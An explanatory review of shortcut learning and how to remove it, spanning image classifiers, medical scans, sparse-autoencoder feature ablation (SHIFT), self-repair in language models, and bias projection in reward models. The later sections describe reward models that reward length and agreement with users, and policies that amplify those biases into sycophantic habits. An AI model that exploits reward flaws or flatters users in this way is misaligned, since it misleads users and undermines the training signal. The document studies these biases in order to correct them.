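One of the largest background shifts that Li and colleagues report for ImageNet comes from SWAG, a family of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. They compared a SWAG network with one of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet.

| Network | Watermark gap | Carton effect | Texture gap, repainted | Texture gap, renditions | Background gap |
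|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 6.7 | 26 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 5.4 |
| SWAG, frozen, with a linear classifier | 7.8 | 18 | 67.3 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| SWAG, fully fine-tuned on ImageNet | 5.4 | 24 | 67.0 | 29.6 | 4.4 |

With a linear classifier on frozen SWAG features, the gap on renditions shrank by 31 points and the background gap nearly doubled. This suggests a trade of texture for background, but less strongly than a repair applied to one model would, because neither network was produced by removing a shortcut from the other. The two also differ in their pretraining images, their training labels and whether ImageNet training could change their features. SWAG's Instagram pretraining images probably include many drawings and paintings, which could make the network better at renditions without changing how much it relies on texture in photographs.

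The last row is also hard to reconcile with a simple trade. The fully fine-tuned network started from the same pretraining and kept much of the advantage on renditions, yet it had a smaller background gap than the network trained only on ImageNet. The wide gap therefore seems to depend on using frozen features with a linear classifier. It was also much less pronounced in a larger SWAG network, whose gap was 7.3 points compared with 6.5 for its ImageNet-only counterpart.

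### A final layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, that targets all three cues at once. Several final layers share the same features. One is trained on the original images, and each of the others on copies altered in one way. Another classifier learns to recognise which alteration an image resembles. For a new image, the ensemble averages the layers' outputs, giving more weight to the layer trained on the alteration that the classifier recognises.

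The table compares the full method with simpler versions.

| Final layers | Watermark gap | Carton effect | Texture gap, repainted | Texture gap, renditions | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, original images only | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| One, all alterations | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| Four, equal weights | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| Four, weighted by alteration | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

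The full ensemble narrowed every gap and kept overall accuracy at about 76%. Most of the improvement on watermarks came from including all the alterations, since a single layer trained on them did almost as well. The ensemble did better than the single layer on repainted images and backgrounds but worse on renditions.

When the four layers were weighted equally, the carton effect was 36, presumably because three of them were not trained against watermarks. The full method therefore leaves the shortcut available in some layers and gives those layers less weight when the classifier detects a watermark. Detecting a watermark requires features that encode it. Similarly, the debiased text classifiers encoded word overlap more strongly even though they relied on it less.

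The method does not need a shortcut label for each image, but someone must name every shortcut in advance and know how to alter it. This partly explains the large gain on repainted images, because the training copies were made with the same repainting technique as the test images. On sketches, the three alterations reduced the accuracy drop only from 52.3 to 51.6 points, and adding another layer trained on edge drawings reduced it to 48.3. On new photographs that were not collected to test a particular shortcut, accuracy was about the same with or without the ensemble.

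Two different accounts of how the data arose can predict exactly the same training images, even if the stable feature is the object's shape in one and its background in the other. Any method needs some knowledge from outside those images to choose between them.

Alavi tried to automate the search for shortcuts. Software captions two groups of images, those that are hard for a classifier and those it classifies confidently and correctly. A language model then uses the differences between the captions to list suspected cues. The procedure edits each cue and measures the change in the classifier's score. It found both UrbanCars shortcuts and the use of gender as a shortcut for hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

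Finding a shortcut was easier than editing it. Exact edits raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%, but edits made by an image generator raised it to only 72.0%. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below the unrepaired model's 44.8%. Where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the accepted edits had changed the type of background.

### Repairs with many cues present

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) tested how well repairs work when there are more cues. It compared seven repairs with ordinary training on CelebA, questions about photographs, and handwritten digits with seven added cues, such as the digit's colour and position. The table shows accuracy averaged over groups for three of the repairs. For the digits, the first two repairs received labels for one cue at a time.

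| Method | CelebA | Digits with seven cues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% |

Reweighting and group DRO helped on CelebA, where the labels covered the main known shortcut, but hurt performance on the digits. Learning from Failure uses no shortcut labels and instead trains one network to rely on easy cues and a second to focus on the examples the first gets wrong. This method did best on the digits but worse than ordinary training on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues ran each method only once on CelebA.

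For six of the seven digit cues, models did worse on examples that broke the usual pattern when the cue was unlabelled than when it was labelled. This shows that repairing one cue does not protect against the others. The comparison is between labelled and unlabelled cues, not between the same cue before and after a repair, so it does not establish that models replace a repaired cue with another.

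The exception was position, which the networks hardly used. Adding layers that supply each pixel's coordinates raised the accuracy gap for position from 2–9 to 11–26 points. The shortcuts a model can move to therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data.

Even with labels for all seven cues, the methods that use labels did worse than ordinary training. On the questions about photographs, ordinary training scored 44.8%, while group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups but only 19.4% with 133,328 groups.

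### Medical images

Medical scans contain several natural shortcuts. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-rays, lists differences between hospitals, signs of a patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers. A model that can no longer use one of these cues may still use the others.

The most direct report of substitution comes from a study of knee X-rays. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes models trained to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, although knees contain no medical evidence of either. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the models relied on patterns such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site, and that attempts to remove these patterns had little success.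 In the same article, Hill says that a model prevented from learning one such pattern will learn another it had previously ignored. The statement gives no figures for how much the models relied on each pattern before and after, so the size of the shift is unclear.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* traced most of the performance of some COVID-19 detectors to shortcuts. Their training data took positive and negative X-rays from separate collections, so any difference between the collections could reveal the diagnosis. The study found that models could learn shortcuts even from more carefully collected data. It also notes that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the same cue works there.

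*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) examined seven visual artifacts in skin lesion images and concluded that the available repairs were not ready to solve the problem. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added an artificial cue to skin images and chest X-rays. Most repairs worked less well when the cue was spread across the image than when it was in one place. Because only one cue was added, the experiment could not show whether a model had moved to another.

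*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measured a different side effect on several image datasets, including skin lesions: whether removing a concept's direction from a network's final representation made a classifier do worse on images that never contained the concept. A linear classifier trained to separate images with and without the concept found the most distinct directions, but removing them still affected other images. This often did more damage than removing directions found by sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. The final classifier stayed frozen, so the damage came from the removal itself and not from retraining that shifted weight to another cue.

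## Features switched off inside a trained model

Reweighting and resampling cannot help when the training data contain no counterexamples, such as when every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Someone who can look inside the classifier can instead find the features that drive its decisions, judge which are irrelevant to the task, and switch those off.

### Splitting activations into features

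A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off rarely removes just one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the model's activations in terms of a larger set of more specific features. It writes each activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is how active feature i is, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises ‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given text. People can then try to label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

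Ablating a feature sets its fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activation. This changes only the vectors in which the feature is active, whereas linear erasure applies one formula to every vector. Ablation also leaves ε unchanged, so any trace of the shortcut in ε remains.

### SHIFT, step by step

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier with a method called SHIFT. They took two occupations from the *Bias in Bios* data and trained only on male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They ran the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and on the larger Gemma-2-2B:

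1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations to tell professors from nurses.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change without each feature. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so the method multiplies a feature's activation by the loss's sensitivity to it. If the activation is 2 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. Keep the features with the largest effects, which numbered 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
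3. Read the texts that most activate each of these features, look at the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to occupation. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, fit a new linear classifier to the altered activations, using the same biased training set.

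The table gives accuracies on the balanced test set. For gender accuracy, a prediction of "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so 50% means the predictions do not follow gender.

| Classifier | Occupation: Pythia | Occupation: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
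| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

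Ablating the features without retraining removed most of the reliance on gender in both models. In Gemma it also overcorrected, and the classifier still misclassified about a quarter of the people even though it no longer followed gender. Retraining repaired that damage. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even when the researchers used gender labels to choose them, because the neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for occupation.

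### Whether gender came back

The retraining in step 5 directly tests for substitution. Gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training set, so training does not favor evidence about the job over evidence about gender. If the ablated activations still contained an easy cue to gender, the new classifier could put weight on it, as the regression put weight on the fence after the grass was removed.

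Reliance on gender stayed low in both models after retraining, although it did not quite fall to the level of the classifiers trained on balanced data. Because the test groups are equal in size, the accuracy gap between people who fit the training pattern and people who break it is twice the difference between gender accuracy and 50%. In Pythia, this gap fell from 75 points to 8 after ablation and to 4 after retraining. In Gemma, it fell from 64 points to 3 after ablation, then rose to 5 after retraining.

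This is better than the LEACE result, where refitting the occupation classifier undid about two thirds of the improvement. But the experiments differ in several ways. The LEACE experiment covered 28 occupations, some of them similar, while this one covered only nurses and professors, who write about very different work. When the text gives strong evidence of the job, a new classifier gains little from a weak cue to gender.

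Retraining changed only the final linear classifier. The language model stayed frozen with the features switched off, so it could not learn new gender features, as it might if the whole network were fine-tuned. The balanced test set also removes only the correlation between profession and gender. If nurses' biographies tended to be shorter than professors' in both the training and test data, a classifier that had switched to using length would still look repaired.

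### When the autoencoder lacks the right features

SHIFT can remove only what the autoencoder represents. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the autoencoder left 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations unexplained. That was small enough for SHIFT to work on gender, but another shortcut might lie mostly in the part the autoencoder misses.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested what happens when features are missing. They cut Pythia's autoencoders from 32,768 features to 4,096 and applied the same repair, but chose features using gender labels instead of a person's judgement. They also tried specialised autoencoders, fine-tuned on text similar to five sample biographies.

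| Autoencoders | Gender: ablated → retrained | Worst group: ablated → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, general | 54.0% → 52.0% | 76.0% → 89.0% |
| Full size, specialised | 53.4% → 51.9% | 88.5% → 89.5% |
| One eighth, general | 68.2% → 68.8% | 48.6% → 57.1% |
| One eighth, specialised | 52.2% → 52.1% | 78.8% → 88.5% |

With the small general autoencoders, the classifier still relied on gender after ablation, and retraining did not help. This looks more like incomplete removal than substitution, because the reliance existed before retraining and hardly increased afterwards. The small specialised autoencoders did far better with the same number of features, so coverage of the relevant concepts mattered more than size.

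The researchers could see the failure in this experiment because they had gender labels for the test set. Someone using SHIFT as intended, on data without counterexamples, would see only that the features they had found were off.

### A shortcut made of pronouns

Gender in biographies is an unusually visible shortcut because most of the information about it is in words such as "she" and "his". Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia come from the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined each word with its context. Ablating those ten alone gives 85.6% accuracy on occupation and 72.3% for the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gives 84% accuracy and 58.5% for the worst group.

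The repair also works without an autoencoder. If pronouns and gendered titles are deleted from the biased training data, a linear classifier fitted to the activations of an early Pythia layer reaches 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. That matches SHIFT with retraining. But the same procedure gives only 86.5% accuracy at the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that deleting such words left gender partly predictable from biographies and that the gaps between men and women persisted. The two results are compatible. Some cues to gender probably survive the deletion here as well, but a classifier that only has to separate nurses from professors can do so without them.

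SHIFT's success therefore shows that the procedure works when the autoencoder has clear features for the shortcut, a person can recognise them as irrelevant, and the model can easily use the intended evidence. With a subtler shortcut, any of these conditions could fail. Marks and colleagues were partly motivated by language models trained on human feedback, where an evaluator's approval and genuinely good behaviour may predict the reward equally well. A feature that responds to confident, well-organised answers could represent either. Even in the biographies, a feature for caring language might reflect nursing or gender, and reading the texts that activate it would not show which.

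Task difficulty may be the most serious gap. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, classifiers moved almost completely to a hidden cue on the tasks they could not learn, but much less on an easy one. Telling nurses from professors is easy, so a classifier retrained without gender had a good alternative to learn. The same test on a harder task would give better evidence of whether feature ablation prevents substitution.

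### Automated versions

SHIFT takes human effort, because someone must read the evidence for every feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it in order to compare autoencoders. Their procedure ranks features by their effect on a biased classifier and gives the top ones to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rates how closely each feature relates to gender and to occupation. After ablating the features that it considers unrelated to the intended concept, the procedure computes

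score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the intended concept − biased accuracy)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that ablation matched training on the right concept. By this formula, the human version of SHIFT on Pythia, without retraining, scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The language model's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This mattered less than it might have, because the autoencoders' scores with the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81 with their scores without it. A simpler variant picks features without the language model, by their effect on a second classifier trained to predict the unwanted concept, but it requires labels for that concept.

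Karvonen and colleagues also applied the test to Amazon reviews, which have both a product category and a star rating. Newer types of autoencoder scored higher than the standard type on both language models. A companion test measures unintended damage to other concepts. It trains one classifier per class, ablates the features most important to one class, and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

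Neither test retrains a classifier after the ablation. They measure how cleanly an autoencoder can remove a concept, but a high score is no evidence that a retrained classifier would ignore the remaining cues.

### A cheaper search on larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that includes retraining. Their method, CircuitLasso, replaces SHIFT's search with a regression that predicts the label from autoencoder features at one layer. An L1 penalty keeps most weights at zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and ablates those related to gender. The table gives accuracies on the same nurse-and-professor task, before and after retraining the final classifier.

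| Model | Method | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5% → 93.1% | 54.0% → 52.0% | 76.0% → 89.0% |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5% → 94.2% | 50.1% → 50.6% | 75.8% → 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 72.8% → 94.2% | 51.6% → 52.4% | 43.7% → 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 77.5% → 95.1% | 50.7% → 52.8% | 50.5% → 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 77.1% → 96.0% | 52.8% → 51.3% | 67.9% → 90.3% |
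| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 81.5% → 96.9% | 50.3% → 50.5% | 69.8% → 91.5% |

After retraining, gender accuracy stayed near 50% in all six cases, compared with 78% to 87% for the unrepaired classifiers. The largest rise was 2.1 points, for CircuitLasso on Gemma-2-2B. So accuracy did not rebound strongly with either way of choosing features, or in a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M.

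CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. Its search took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends interpreting features. The accuracy results are less informative because the dataset does not separate the methods well. A concept bottleneck, which classifies each text only by its similarity to a list of named concepts, reached 94.7% accuracy on Gemma-2-9B, and 91.5% on its worst group.

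### Backup heads

A removed contribution can return even without retraining. After an ablation, the later parts of a language model receive different inputs, and their outputs can change in ways that partly make up for the loss.

This happens because of how language models pass information between layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

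Researchers first noticed the compensation in a simple task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a typical prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and GPT-2 small, an early language model, gets about 80% of such prompts right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how it does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name, which they called "backup name movers", began to do so.

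### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is how much the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
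- The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it can respond.

In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. On one prompt, for instance, ablating layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. The Hydra effect is named after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off.

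Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Some of the compensation came from attention layers that contributed more, and some came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lower it less when that answer has less support. By layer 23, the MLPs provided nearly all of the compensation.

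One early explanation for these backups was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout.

### Why the output recovers

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct word's logit and the change in the head's direct effect when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

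They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from one word to the next. For some words, the prediction improved when they ablated a head that had been helping.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose a word has a logit of 10.5, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head would lower the logit to 10.0, but if the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, the logit is 10.2, a drop of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they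 treat the figure as a rough guide.

In a second mechanism, later components stop counteracting the one that was removed, as in the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often produced much of this effect, but which ones depended on the text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small with a similar role. It lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if that word has already appeared in the text. When the earlier prediction is gone, the head has nothing to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

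Rushing and Nanda also consider a broader hypothesis, in which each layer's role is to improve a draft answer held in the residual stream. A later head that can copy names would then do so only if no earlier head had. As evidence, backup name movers copy names in some ordinary texts, and they start doing so when given the input that regular name movers normally get. But some other kinds of heads do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis cannot account for all heads.

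More recent work suggests that some correction between layers is routine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had just added. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Doubling the earlier layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the researchers removed the contribution instead, the next layer often partly replaced it by adding something in the same direction.

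They caution that this replacement may have a different cause from the everyday correction. GPT-2 does not show that correction at all, so the correction cannot explain the backup heads found there. If the correction is as common in newer models as it appears to be, the next layer removes some of the features that an autoencoder finds at one layer, and switching those features off would change little.

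### Redundancy is not substitution

The self-repair studies ablated components that were doing legitimate work, such as copying the right name or recalling a fact. They show that language models contain redundancy, but none tested whether a model deprived of one shortcut moves to another. That would happen if later components restored the answer by using a different misleading cue, for example if a classifier with its pronoun features switched off began to respond more to first names.

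The studies show that a feature's influence on the output can partly return after the feature is ablated, so checking only the ablated layer is not enough to evaluate a repair. SHIFT's evaluation avoids this problem because it measures gender accuracy from the classifier's final predictions, which already include the effect of any compensation inside the language model.

Self-repair can also keep a search from finding a shortcut. Suppose two components can each supply a person's gender, but the second acts only when the first does not. Ablating the first barely changes the output because the second takes over, and ablating only the second changes nothing. A search that ablates one component at a time would rank both as unimportant, even though the classifier depends on gender. Ablating both together would reveal the shortcut, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of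 components, and testing pairs could still miss a shortcut whose backup has its own backup.

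## Bias directions projected out of reward models

A reward model's scores are used to train another model, the policy, so a small bias in the scores can become a large one in the policy, whereas a biased occupation classifier harms only its own predictions. Researchers have therefore tried to remove biases from reward models directly. One method is a projection much like those used to erase gender from word vectors.

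### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a label for the answer that people preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so any feature that accompanies preferred answers can raise the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators told to choose the more informative answer, which is usually also longer. In the test data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the longer answer was preferred in 58% of pairs. Confident wording and agreement with the user can raise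 the score in the same way if people tend to choose such answers.

Suppose a reward model had learned only length. To match the 58%, it would score the longer answer ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, points higher. Policy training usually rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original language model with strength β. The best policy for that objective multiplies an answer's odds by e^(s/β) when its score is s points higher. If β is 0.1, a 0.32-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 25. A language model that originally wrote long and short answers equally often would now write long ones 96% of the time.

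Some systems skip the training and use best-of-N selection, which generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This also favours whatever the reward model wrongly rewards.

### Subtracting the average difference

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. To correct a bias towards length, they proceed as follows:

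1. Collect a concise and a verbose correct answer to each of many questions.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record the activation vector h at the last token, just before the model turns it into a score.
3. Subtract the average vector for concise answers from the average for verbose ones, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
4. Project p out of the activation of each new answer, as with gender in the word vectors, and compute the score from what is left.

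The final step of a reward model is usually linear, with a weight vector w. In that case

corrected score = original score − (w·p)(p·h)

The term p·h measures how far the answer's activation lies in the verbose direction, and w·p measures how much the reward model rewards that. If the model penalises verbosity, w·p is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose answers. The procedure therefore works whether the model favours or penalises verbosity.

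The weights stay frozen, but the projection can still change how much the reward depends on other features whose directions overlap with p. Suppose w·p is 2, and hedging an answer moves h by one unit in a direction that overlaps with p by 0.3, because hedged answers are wordier. If hedging originally lowered the reward by 1 point, it lowers it by 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 points after the projection. The bonus for length had been offsetting part of the penalty for hedging, much as a correct background offset a misleading object in the car images.

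### Long answers and the overcorrection

For each grade-school maths question, Fein and colleagues generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether it is the original or the verbose rewrite. The table shows how often each model picked the correct answer before and after the projection.

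| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, so its 83.7% score came from length. The projection removed that shortcut and left the model performing at chance, because it could not judge the maths.

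The four newer models had the opposite bias, toward short answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy dropped by 25 points when the correct answer was verbose, because it often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Its developers and Skywork's had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it should not exceed the penalty for a wrong answer. The projection recovered 19 of the 25 points the AllenAI model lost, but only about 2 of the 7.5 that Skywork-Llama-8B lost.

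The direction came from maths answers, so Fein and colleagues also tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa model. Average accuracy across the five models went from 70.1% to 69.3%. They report that this is statistically no worse than before, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points. The DeBERTa model lost 2.2 points and the AllenAI model lost 1.9.

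A small drop in accuracy on preference data does not always mean the reward model was damaged, because the shortcut raises accuracy on that data. When Zhao and colleagues removed length bias with a different method, their reward models did worse on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, better on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one, and slightly worse overall.

In the AllenAI model, the projection raised the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.369 to 0.441, as expected when it removes a penalty on length. But the correlation was already positive before the projection, even though the model penalised verbosity in maths. Longer answers on the benchmark may often be better, so the correlation alone does not show which way a model is biased.

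### Hedging, confidence and position

Fein and colleagues had their clearest success with hedging. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

The corrected models also responded to hedging more sensibly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always favoured the direct version of a correct answer over the hedged one. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. This gap is a useful signal of the model's own uncertainty, which the blanket penalty on hedging had hidden.

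The correction can easily go too far. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model favoured and whether the model could answer the question. They scaled the subtracted part by a strength α. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at the usual strength of 1 but vanished at 1.5. In Skywork-Llama-8B, whose labels were more informative before the correction, a strength of 1 reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13. The best strength therefore depends on how much useful information the direction carries in each model.

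Reward models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options. In the DeBERTa model, the projection cut the standard deviation of multiple-choice maths accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The standard deviation barely changed in Skywork-Llama-8B (7.6 before, 7.7 after).

### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy by adding a sentence in which the user suggests an answer to the question. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly without the suggestion. The researchers then projected out the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the user. The table shows selected results, with the first column of percentages covering questions the model could answer without the suggestion and the second covering questions it could not.

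| Reward model and questions | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

Where the projection reduced harmful agreement, it usually reduced helpful agreement by more. In the last row, it made both worse. This seems to be because the models represent the two kinds of agreement similarly. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The projection therefore removes agreement in general, including agreement with correct answers from the user.

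### Simple and entangled biases

Fein and colleagues divide biases into two classes. Low-complexity biases, such as those for length, hedging and position, lie mostly along one direction that can be removed with little harm to the model. High-complexity biases, such as agreement and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, are entangled with useful information, so no single projection can remove them without also removing some of that information.

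Fein and colleagues measured style by whether an answer was more predictable to one language model than to a panel of others. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models tested, the average strength of the correlation was about 0.1. These correlations do not control for answer quality, so they could partly reflect good answers being especially predictable to some models. Fein and colleagues argue that a projection cannot fix the problem, because style is mixed with content and its effect varies from prompt to prompt.

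As separate evidence for the two classes, they applied one round of iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had used on the biographies, and checked how well a linear classifier could detect each bias before and after. For hedging, the AUC fell from 0.81–1.00 to 0.52–0.56, as one would expect of a simple bias. But it also fell for style, from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, while for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it was still 0.77 after the first removal. The behavioural results are a better basis for the division, because this test measures only how the models encode a bias and does not separate the classes cleanly. Removing the hedging direction made the reward models more useful, while removing the agreement direction made them less helpful to users who were right. The confidence labels fall in between, since the same correction helped some models and harmed others.

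### Fitting a curve to length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) offer an alternative in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that needs no access to activations. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by local regression, which predicts the score at each length from answers of similar length, and subtract the prediction. This assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the method also subtracts part of the score that reflects their quality.

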